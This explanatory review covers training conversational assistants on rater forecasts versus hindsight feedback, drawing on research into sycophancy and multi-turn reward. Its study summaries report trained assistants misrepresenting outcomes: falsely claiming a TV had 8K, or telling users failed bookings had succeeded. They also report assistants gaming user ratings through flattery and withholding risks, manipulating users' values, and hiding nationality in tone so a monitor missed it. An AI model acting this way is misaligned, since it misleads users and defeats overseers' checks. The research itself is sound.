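To find out how common such conversations are, researchers need a sample that wasn't selected for harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to screen and label 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

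The label is a kind of forecast of what the conversation might lead to in the user's life. But the model assigned it after reading the whole conversation, and in most cases nobody could check whether the harm followed.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had a moderate or severe risk of some kind. The labels were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a model that called mild cases moderate would still count as matching.

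Of the three kinds of risk, distortion of a user's beliefs usually got worse over the conversation, as the user looked for confirmation, got it and built on it. The other two, handing over decisions and handing over moral judgments, usually stayed about the same from turn to turn. A forecast is more useful for distorted beliefs, because the early replies look milder than what comes later. When users hand over decisions or moral judgments, a rater can already see the problem in a few early turns.

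Sharma and colleagues then checked how users had rated such conversations, using more than 500,000 with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings cover whole conversations and come from the people best placed to notice a problem.

| What the model found in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
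| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

The second and third rows differ mainly in whether the user had found out. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or helped them write, and many regretted it at once. One wrote "it wasn't me". Something similar might happen in the family conversation if the man posted the itemised list and then heard from his sister. Most people who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret, so they had no reason to give a thumbs-down.

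The risky replies may not have caused the good ratings. People who want confirmation may be generous raters in general, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply at the same point. Training on these ratings would still reward conversations that some users later regretted.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which it began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't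 fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that before the model's release, some of OpenAI's testers thought it seemed slightly "off". The company released it anyway because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy. Asking them a specific question, such as whether the model would end up encouraging a user's bad plan within ten turns, might have given the company something more definite to weigh against the ratings.

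Huang and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and academic researchers that harmful social behaviour becomes more common as a conversation gets longer. Moore and colleagues describe changes that OpenAI announced in August 2025, including directing ChatGPT users to crisis lines and sending conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed likely to hurt someone. These measures respond to danger that a user has already expressed, whereas a forecast would come earlier.

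### What happens outside the chat

A log ends when the user stops typing, and someone who acts on bad advice and regrets it a week later may never tell the assistant. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their counts of actual harm as a lower bound. They also had to judge each conversation separately, although a person may return to the same subject every day for months. Conversely, a conversation that looks alarming may have done no harm, because the user was writing fiction or had already talked to a doctor.

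Hindsight is another limitation. A reader who knows that a conversation ended in a delusion will find warning signs in its first ten messages, but many harmless conversations probably contain the same signs. Most of the labels also come from language models, which may miss the same problems as the assistants they are assessing. For example, a model that tends to agree with users could easily fail to flag another model's excessive agreement.

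No one in these studies was asked to read the start of a conversation and forecast the rest. But two of the cases include enough detail to work out roughly what a rater could have known.

### An order that a rater could have forecast

In one test conversation, a coffee customer asks for the total for a flat white, then asks how much caffeine it contains and whether it is stronger than a latte, and finally says "ok cool, just confirm my order". After such an interruption, the agent is known to sometimes lose track of which order it had proposed, or change the price without saying so.

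Suppose a rater sees only the first question and its answer, and has to forecast whether the agent will mishandle the order. A rater new to the system has no reason to expect trouble and might say 5%. A rater who has read earlier logs knows about the fault, and also knows that people often ask about a drink before they buy it, so they might say 15% at first and 50% after the two questions about caffeine. These percentages are invented, but raters do differ in this way because nearly all of the useful information is about the agent's habits, and very little of it is in the prefix.

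Failures like this suit forecasting well because they recur, so raters can learn them, and the outcome is easy to check in the order record. As with the booking services, a false alarm leads only to one extra question. But once people know a fault this precisely, engineers can fix it or write an automatic test for it, and the company no longer needs a forecast. Forecasts would be most useful while experienced raters have a sense of what tends to go wrong but nobody has written it down.

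No one could have foreseen the dairy allergy from the question about the cart, because the customer hadn't mentioned it. Raters could first forecast the mistake after the customer's last message, before the agent replied.

### A spiral that a rater would probably have missed

One of the 19 users in the study of delusional spirals began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. The start of that conversation looks like any other writing session, so a rater who forecast a delusion from it would have to do the same for very many other people who write fiction with a chatbot.

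Later prefixes contain more information. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 harmed users to model how delusional messages follow one another. For a typical user in their data, the model is roughly

log-odds that a user's message is delusional = −2.98 + 1.25 × (chatbot's recent delusions) + 1.01 × (user's recent delusions)

where each delusional message counts for up to 1 and then fades. With no delusional messages so far, the chance is about 5%. A delusional message from the chatbot raises it to as much as 15%, and if the user has just sent one too, to as much as 33%. The chatbot's effect on the user halves in less than one user message, and the user's effect on themselves halves in about two and a half. One strange claim early in a conversation therefore has little bearing on what happens fifty messages later. A steady run of them matters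 much more, because each arrives before the effect of the last has faded.

The model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. Mehta and colleagues caution that this shows only that one kind of message tends to precede another, not that chatbots cause delusions. They also found that the chatbot's accumulated influence was strongest on its own later messages. Even when a user dropped the subject for a while, the chatbot tended to return to it. A rater forecasting a spiral should probably give equal weight to whether the chatbot keeps repeating a claim and how excited the user sounds.

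So a rater who saw a run of delusional messages from both sides could reasonably forecast more of them. Whether the rater could forecast harm is much less clear. Everyone in this data was harmed, so it can't be used to estimate a false positive rate. Severe cases are also rare. In 100,000 ordinary Claude conversations, about 76 would involve a severe risk of false beliefs. A rater with the 80% recall and 20% false positive rate of the forecaster in the first section would catch about 61 of them and raise about 20,000 false alarms, so only about three alerts in a thousand would be right. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, only about 6% of alerts would be right.

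About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carry at least a moderate risk of some kind, so the same rater would be right in about one alert out of four. That might be good enough for an assistant to ask a question or suggest that the user talk to a friend, but not for anything that would embarrass or restrict users flagged by mistake.

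## Showing raters what happened next

Developers can let a conversation continue and ask for the rating afterwards, instead of asking raters to forecast where it is heading. A rating from someone who has seen what a reply led to is called hindsight feedback. Without that knowledge, the rating is called foresight feedback, and it often contains a forecast even if nobody asked for one. In the family conversation about the care-home bill, a hindsight rater would read on to the public post at turn 6 before judging the firm draft at turn 4.

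Raters who are shown what happened next don't have to forecast it, which people do rather badly. But someone has to wait for the later events or simulate them, and an assistant trained on outcomes may learn to influence those outcomes in ways nobody wanted.

### Waiting for the real outcome

Much of what makes advice good or bad happens after the chat. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

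Opinions can also change within weeks. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had just set goals with a chatbot were more willing than a control group to recommend the experience, by 0.86 standard deviations at first and 0.32 two weeks later. Some of the drop may be ordinary fading of enthusiasm, but a developer who used only the first ratings would have overestimated how much people valued the chatbot.

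A larger experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. The AI groups had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers measured both how people felt about the AI and how satisfied they were with their social lives. As the title indicates, the flattering AI harmed people's dealings with each other, and nobody could have seen that harm in a single transcript.

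Studies like these are the best evidence about outcomes, but they are too slow for everyday training, which can require thousands of comparisons. They also measure the effect of a whole assistant, so they don't show which reply caused the harm.

### One more exchange

Letting the conversation run for one more exchange takes far fewer resources. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) used this method to teach models when to ask a question instead of answering. They asked several assistants in May 2024, "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback. Neither asked which sport the user meant.

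The researchers suspect that ordinary ratings encourage this, since a complete answer looks more helpful than a question. Their alternative, double-turn preferences, judges the first reply by whether the next one gives users what they wanted. Suppose five people ask the football question, three of them thinking of soccer and two of American football. The procedure is:

1. The model writes several possible replies, some of them answers and some of them questions.
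2. If a reply is a question, each person answers it according to what they meant, and the model then gives each of them a final answer.
3. Each reply's score is the share of people who ended up with the answer they expected.
4. If an answer and a question tie, the answer wins, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

| First reply | Three soccer fans | Two American football fans | Score |
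|---|---|---|---|
| Names Ronaldo | Right | Wrong | 60% |
| Names Burrow | Wrong | Right | 40% |
| Asks which sport | Right | Right | 100% |
| Asks whether they mean this year or all time, then assumes soccer | Right | Wrong | 60% |

If the five people had voted on the first reply alone, naming Ronaldo would probably have won by three votes to two. When they also see the next exchange, the question about the sport wins because it works for everyone. The question about the year only ties with naming Ronaldo, and a tie goes to the direct answer.

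Zhang and colleagues used simulated users instead of live raters. They took real Google searches for which annotators had recorded one or more acceptable answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user expected. A language model wrote those users' replies. The table gives results on 1,960 test questions for three small open models. The score is an F1 out of 100 that compares the answers users got with the ones they expected.

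| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitates examples of clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then trained on double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn preferences beat the ordinary reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The comparison favors them a little, because their labels came from the same kind of question as the test, while the ordinary reward model was trained on general chat data. Still, the ordinary reward model slightly lowered Llama 3's score, so it was clearly poor at identifying useful questions.

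The models in the last three rows always ask a question, which would soon annoy people, so the researchers trained another version to choose between asking and answering. They counted a direct answer as the right choice only if the question was unambiguous and the model's answer would have been correct. They report an improvement of about 3% over existing methods. With Llama 2, the new version chose correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the best competing method and 55.4% for choosing at random.

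But another rival was better at recognising which questions people had labelled as ambiguous, with 59.0% accuracy against 53.7%. The version that could choose whether to ask had an F1 of 24.3, well below the 32.8 for always asking. The method seems much better at teaching a model what to ask than when to ask.

The simulated users also had an unrealistic advantage. The language model that wrote their replies could see the answer they were hoping for, which a real user wouldn't know yet. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but subtler hints may have remained. Such hints might partly explain why asking a clarifying question helped even when the original question was unambiguous. On those questions, Llama 2 scored 38.3 after double-turn training, compared with 25.4 when it answered at once.

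### How a reply can distort a forecast

Sometimes the result appears only after the user has left the chat and acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study this case by simulating what the user does next. The name stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They distinguish two quantities:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the person believes after the conversation

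hindsight value = expected utility, given what a separate model of the world predicts

Utility here means the total benefit from the person's later decisions. Under both definitions, the conversation affects what the person decides. Under the first, it also affects how well they expect the decision to turn out, so the assistant can raise the score without helping them.

Their main example is a shopping chatbot that knows the features of three products. The customer doesn't, and needs one particular feature. The customer's utility is

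- 0 for buying nothing,
- −1 for buying a product without the feature,
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, for buying a suitable one.

So a customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when another cost $1,438 gets 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

In one test case, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three options had it. One version of the chatbot said so, while another claimed that two of them did. Suppose the customer is 95% sure that this claim is right and buys the cheaper of those two.

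| Chatbot's reply | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Two have 8K (false) | Buys one | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 | −1 |

Training on foresight value would reward the false claim. The forecast is wrong because the customer's only information came from the chatbot, not because the customer is careless or bad at forecasting.

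Trajectory forecasts have the same weakness if raters know only what is in the transcript. A rater with the product list would forecast the customer's disappointment as soon as the false claim appeared. So giving raters an independent source of facts may help more than training them to forecast.

Hindsight also needs to extend far enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees *N* steps of what follows, then the events after that can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

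γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps, out of a possible total of 10, and about 0.05 after fifty. A few steps may therefore be too few if the main consequences come late.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

In the shopping experiment, Llama 3.1 70B played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy from each and chose the store that had served the customer better. Under immediate feedback, it made this choice right after the conversations. Under hindsight feedback, it first received information on whether the product it had bought had the feature the customer needed. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons of each kind.

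They then trained Llama 2 7B as the chatbot in two ways. PPO uses a reward model, as in OpenAI's method, while DPO trains the chatbot directly on the stored comparisons. Satisfaction in the table runs from −1 to 1.

| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

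Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative utility, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

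With hindsight, satisfaction was much lower but utility was positive. The simulation didn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers predicted outcomes with the chatbot's own, much smaller model instead of the large one, utility under PPO was still 0.12. But predicting whether a television has 8K resolution is much easier than predicting how a sister will react to a message.

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants and gave each of them one of ten shopping problems. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Both chatbots were based on Llama 3 8B. Participants could ask about the feature or the price, then decide whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product was suitable. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

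| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The second rating shows a clear difference between the two chatbots, but a company that collected only the first would see almost none and might even pick the worse chatbot.

These people tested the finished chatbots, though, while all the training feedback came from simulated customers. In a separate check on ten problems, the simulated customer always preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people. That is encouraging, but with only ten problems the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 70%. The purchases were also imaginary, and the chatbots answered from a prewritten script.

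### Consequences the rater never sees

Hindsight doesn't help when a consequence stays hidden. In one of the RLHS test cases, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. A rater shown that the racks were adjustable would count this as a success, although the customer had spent $180 more than necessary. The researchers also tried showing raters the features of every product, which would expose this kind of mistake, but that information is rarely available outside a simulation.

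Rating a ticket booking too early causes the same problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an assistant on ratings from simulated users whose bookings always failed because of a technical error. The users couldn't see the error and gave low ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of booking. Users who rated the assistant one exchange later still wouldn't know that the booking had failed, but users who rated it after arriving without a ticket would.

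### Asking someone the assistant has changed

People's values can also change during a conversation, so their rating can depend on when they give it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries leads to higher satisfaction than nagging her, so it gradually persuades her not to mind. In the end Alice eats badly, feels fine about it and would give the assistant full marks, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

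In another of their examples, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob as he is now values this at −100, but as a believer he would value it at +100. If Bob rates each exposure as it happens, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so the AI needs three steps to get a positive total. If Bob gives his rating only at the end, manipulating him gets the AI a positive rating after a single step, because he is already a believer when he gives it.

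Williams and colleagues trained an assistant in a similar situation. Simulated users asked whether they should try something risky, such as smoking or gambling. Those who went ahead had a good experience, at least at first, and rated the assistant's later replies higher. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, since harmful choices don't usually make people happier with their advisers. But some people enjoy a first cigarette, and the serious harm would come long after any rating.

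Looking further ahead can still help when people eventually notice the harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks now but reduces people's trust in a site later. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may not. They conclude that no single horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

A forecast from an outside rater avoids some of this, because the assistant hasn't been influencing the rater. Someone who reads Alice's first request could forecast that she will soon be happily eating fast food, and a developer could count this as a bad outcome whatever Alice says later. But judging every outcome by a person's original wishes also has risks. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man starts therapy with a chatbot while still believing in unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot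 trained on his initial preferences might encourage those ways of thinking and make it harder for him to change.

### A loan decision that brought the problem back

Simulated outcomes can reward manipulation even if no person is involved. Farquhar and colleagues, who favour training on an overseer's forecasts, tested this with a language model that reviewed loan applications in two steps. First it rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Then it decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

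Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in its tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", the model warned that the applicant had very little money to spare. The second step used the tone to make the rewarded decision, and the monitor did not detect this.

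The loan decisions no longer depended on nationality when the researchers trained each step separately and had another model approve the first step without seeing the decision. They then based the approval on a simulated outcome. A fixed copy of the model read each rewritten application and made a decision, and the researchers used the result of that decision to score the rewriting. The hidden signals returned, because a sentence containing a signal that the fixed copy could use earned a higher score.

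Farquhar and colleagues note that RLHS addresses sycophancy, whereas they are concerned with manipulation over several steps. They expect foresight feedback to be safer for future systems.

The shopping and loan results are compatible. In the shop, the chatbot could change what the customer believed but not whether the television had 8K resolution. The simulated outcome depended on the actual resolution, so the chatbot no longer gained by making a false claim. In the loan test, the score itself was wrong because it rewarded discrimination, so an accurate simulation showed the model how to get a high score by discriminating.

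So simulated outcomes escape the concern only when they depend on facts the assistant can't alter, rather than on the opinion of someone it has been persuading, and when the score measures what the developer wants, rather than rewarding a trick. An imperfect simulator gives some protection, since a model can't learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. But Farquhar and colleagues consider this far weaker protection than a forecast from someone who hasn't seen the outcome.

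The family conversation is a difficult case. A simulation could easily show whether the assistant writes the public post. Whether the simulated man is glad he posted it depends on how a language model plays him and his sister, and his approval might mostly reflect how well the assistant had justified his anger. A developer could reasonably use hindsight for the first question and an outside rater's forecast for the second.

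### The missing test of raters' forecasts

Choosing between forecasts and hindsight would be easier if someone had tested both on the same conversations. A brief search found no published study that trained an assistant on human raters' forecasts of where its conversations were heading, or that checked such forecasts against what happened, although the search could have missed one.

Some studies come close to this approach. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters ranked replies from people and AI systems after imagining that someone had followed the advice for several months. This makes raters think about consequences, but a ranking shows only which advice they expect to work. *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (2024) describes forecasts of how an unfinished conversation will end, such as whether a negotiation will lead to a deal, and scores them with the Brier score. The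 question and score are the right kind, but the examples concern how two speakers get on or whether they reach a deal, rather than whether an assistant has helped someone.

Even forecasts by machines seem to have had few tests of this sort. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 113 works on systems that interact with people or other agents. In nine of them, the main experiments had a real person respond to an action that the system or the researchers had chosen. Only two of those nine also scored a forecast of the response, one about a tutoring program and one about people's trust in a robot. A closer check of 25 papers on language models found no experiment that did both. The review doesn't cover the whole field.

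The researchers insist on a chosen action because recorded conversations show only correlations, as with the politeness cues on Wikipedia. For example, negotiators may make concessions mostly when they already expect a deal, so a forecaster could learn that concessions come before deals without learning whether a concession would make a deal more likely.

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment to avoid this. At one point in a negotiation, a forecaster estimates how likely the other person is to agree after each of two prepared messages. A coin toss decides which message the person gets, and the researchers score the forecast for that message. To succeed, the forecaster must beat two other forecasters, one that sees the conversation but not the message and one that knows only how often each message works on average.

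The same design would work for raters. In the earlier forecasts for the family conversation, the chance of an accusation was 35% after the firm draft, 15% after the question about money and 25% before either reply. If these probabilities were exactly right, knowing the reply would improve the average Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.1775. Researchers would need roughly 560 separate conversations like this one for an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference. That would be a lot for a laboratory study, but a company with millions of users could easily collect them.

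Researchers would also have to choose carefully which outcome raters forecast, because scoring forecasts can bring back the loan problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if a prediction market supplied the approval, traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward without mentioning the trick. Raters paid to predict users' thumbs-up ratings could likewise learn that flattery gets good ratings, and their accurate forecasts would then train the assistant to flatter.

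Accurate forecasts may not lead to a better assistant either. In the tutoring study that Jiang and Wang describe, forecasts of learners' responses improved, but the teaching policy chosen using those forecasts earned less reward. After testing raters' forecasts, researchers would still have to train one assistant on the forecasts and another on hindsight feedback, then compare how real users fared with each.

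## Training on the whole conversation

A rating of 2 for the family conversation covers three replies, so a training algorithm has to determine how much less likely to make each one. Human forecasts could be used to estimate how much each reply contributed to the low rating, but in the published methods software makes that estimate, usually after simulating a very large number of conversations.

The simplest method gives every reply the score of its whole conversation, so the friendly reminder at turn 2 and the public post at turn 6 both get a 2. The reminder's score is unfair in this one conversation, but friendly reminders also appear in conversations that end well, so with enough conversations their average score will be about right.

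But training on whole conversations can take a lot of them. Suppose an assistant writes ten replies, and each adds a random amount with a variance of 1 to the final score. A developer wants to know which of two options is better for the eighth reply. If the developer compares separate conversations, the luck in the other nine replies adds a variance of 9 to each score. If both conversations share their first seven replies, only the last two differ by luck, and the variance is 2. Comparing separate conversations therefore takes 4.5 times as many conversations for the same precision.

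Only a simulated user can react to the same beginning twice, which is one reason why most of this research relies on simulators.

### Learning from complete lessons

Shani and colleagues train a model on a judge's choice between two finished conversations. In their main test, the model in training plays a teacher, and another model plays a student with particular habits, such as getting anxious in lectures and preferring discussion. In one example, the teacher calls class discussions a waste of time, and the student ends the lesson. In another, the teacher agrees to try a discussion, and the student says they understand.

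The method has four steps:

1. The teacher has two complete conversations about the same topic.
2. A preference model estimates the probability that the first conversation is better than the second. It has learned from the choices of Gemini Ultra, a large Google model.
3. A value model reads each prefix of a conversation and predicts how well the finished version will do in such comparisons.
4. If the conversation does better than the value model predicted, training makes the reply after that prefix more likely. If it does worse, training makes the reply less likely.

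The quantity behind this is a version of Q from reinforcement learning:

Q(s, a) = expected probability that the finished conversation beats a rival one, if the teacher gives reply *a* after prefix *s*

Shani and colleagues also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The rival conversation starts from the beginning, not from prefix *s*, so a reply can't get a high value just for being the best one available in a lesson that has already gone wrong.

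The value model is a network that forecasts the conversation's trajectory, though no person sees its forecasts. In an idealised setting, the method provably converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy exists even if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores could represent.

The experiment also included two teachers that learned from comparisons of single replies. For the first, the judge was told to compare two replies by their effect on the whole conversation. Shani and colleagues say that raters of multi-turn data often get this instruction, which comes close to asking for a forecast. For the second, a simulation played out the conversation after each reply, and the judge compared the endings. The table shows how often each teacher won when another language model compared finished lessons.

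| What the teacher learned from | Against a teacher that only imitates examples | Against the teacher judged on effects |
|---|---|---|
| Each reply's effect, as the judge saw it | 84% | – |
| Simulated endings after each reply | 80% | 49% |
| Scores for complete conversations | 79% | 60% |
| Direct comparisons of complete conversations | 91% | 65% |

Judging a reply's likely effect worked about as well as playing out the conversation. This is modest evidence for forecasts, but teachers trained either way did worse than those trained on complete conversations. Shani and colleagues suspect that the effect of a single reply is hard to judge, and point out that estimates of value become biased as the teacher changes. Judgments of finished lessons avoid this bias, because the same lesson is equally good whichever teacher gave it.

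The advantage was larger when Gemini Ultra made the comparisons. The best method beat the teacher judged on effects in 72% of comparisons with a model of 770 million parameters, and in at least 93% with one of 3 billion. Both models are very small by current standards. Gemini supplied the preferences and a model played the student, so the method used no human forecasts or verdicts.

In a second test, the model sold cars to a simulated customer and tried to get the highest price. Training on comparisons of complete conversations gave an average score of 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 from training directly on the price. As with the requests for charity donations, the measure of success reflected only one side's interest, here the dealer's.

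### Restarting from the middle

Gao and colleagues use shared beginnings in their method, REFUEL, and don't need a value model. The assistant talks to a simulated user, and the software then goes back to a randomly chosen point, has the assistant write a different reply and continues from there to the end. An existing reward model scores both complete conversations. Training then adjusts the assistant so that, as nearly as possible,

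(1/η) × [ln(new P(A) / old P(A)) − ln(new P(B) / old P(B))] = r(conversation with A) − r(conversation with B)

where P is the probability that the assistant gives a reply, r is the reward for the whole conversation, and η controls how far one round of training can move the assistant.

Suppose that in the family conversation the question about the sister's money leads to a reward of 0.6 and the firm draft leads to 0.2. With η = 1, the odds of asking the question rather than giving the draft should rise by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5. If the assistant had been equally likely to give either reply, it would now ask the question 60% of the time.

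A single pair of endings can mislead because the draft might turn out well by luck. But the difference in rewards is right on average, so the errors tend to cancel over many pairs. The method predicts the difference between two futures, the same comparison a rater would make by forecasting after each of two replies.

REFUEL also deals with a mismatch in ordinary training, where an assistant often learns to continue conversations that another model began. In use, it has to continue its own, including its own mistakes. Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had GPT-4 compare its replies with those of the original model in 500 conversations of five exchanges each. These are some of the win rates:

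| Assistant | First exchange | Third | Fifth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the last reply of stored conversations | 51.6% | 45.4% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Trained on the last reply of its own conversations | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model | 70.4% | 61.0% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

Training on the assistant's own conversations instead of stored ones raised the average by 7.5 points, while counting later exchanges added only 2.4. REFUEL beat the much larger model by three to four points in the fourth and fifth exchanges, but with 500 conversations, that margin could be luck.

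Another test took the users' questions from existing datasets, so they didn't change in response to the assistant. On one dataset, REFUEL won 80% of comparisons with the original model. Assistants trained on later rewards but from stored beginnings won about 34%, so training on later rewards can make an assistant much worse if the conversations start from the wrong points. None of this training used human forecasts or human judgments of the finished conversations.

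### Scoring a reply by its simulated future

Double-turn preferences look one exchange ahead, and RLHS looks ahead to what the user does after the chat. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, look several exchanges ahead within the conversation. Their reward for a reply is

reward = average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)

R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

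The measure of task success depends on the job, such as whether a program passes its tests. Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets its weight. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and is given the user's goal, which the assistant doesn't see. Each continuation stops after a window of *w* exchanges to save computation.

One example shows why the window matters. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A is a finished function that also removes punctuation and common words, though the user didn't ask for that. Reply B is a question about which options the user wants.

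| How the reply is scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the reply, as a language model rates it | A is better |
| Task success now | Both get zero, because A is wrong and B has no answer yet |
| Task success, length and engagement now (*w* = 0) | B is slightly better |
| The same after two or three more exchanges | B is much better |

On a document-writing task, Wu and colleagues compared windows of one, two and three exchanges with the immediate rewards. All three windows gave better documents, less text to read and more engagement than the immediate rewards. Wider windows were generally better, but two exchanges seemed the best balance between results and computation.

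Across writing, coding and maths, the trained model's task results were on average 18.5% better than those of an untrained model told to ask questions. The absolute gains were smaller. Accuracy in maths, for example, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. Engagement rose by 46%, which isn't surprising because it was part of the reward.

The trained model also asked more questions when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, training raised the rate at which it asked for clarification from 16% to 53% on ambiguous questions, and from 10% to 28% on clear ones. Models trained on double-turn preferences had more trouble learning when to ask than what to ask.

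People took part only at the end, to test the result. Wu and colleagues had 201 crowdworkers each write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight exchanges. Compared with people using the base model, those using CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. Ratings of the base model fell as the conversation went on, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. One person complained that the base model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

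This is better evidence than a simulation, but participants rated the assistants immediately, as the shoppers in the RLHS study did before they learned what they had bought. The timing probably matters less for a blog post, since people can see the finished document.

### Reward models for long conversations

All three methods need a way to score finished conversations. Human verdicts are slow to collect, so developers would like to use a reward model, but the usual training data doesn't prepare it well for this task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that in common preference datasets, most pairs consist of two single replies, or of two conversations that are identical up to the last reply. A model trained on such pairs may not learn to judge whether a conversation as a whole makes sense.

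To fix this, Li and colleagues created pairs that differ in several replies. They took the start of an existing conversation and continued it in two ways, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant. In the good version, the assistant answers the user's requests. In the bad version, it invents a similar request each time and answers that instead, so the replies are well written but miss the point. They added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on them.

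The new reward model was slightly better at judging single replies, and accuracy on a standard test rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. In a test on conversations, it chose the best of two, four or eight replies in each of three exchanges. Gemini rated the resulting conversations above those produced with the ordinary reward model, and the gap generally grew with the number of replies to choose from.

Gemini had also written the training pairs and played the user in this test, so the reward model may have partly learned Gemini's preferences. Every bad reply in the new pairs answers the wrong question, so these pairs, like those in RankJudge, leave out failures that can't be seen in any single reply.

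#### Six sessions of counselling

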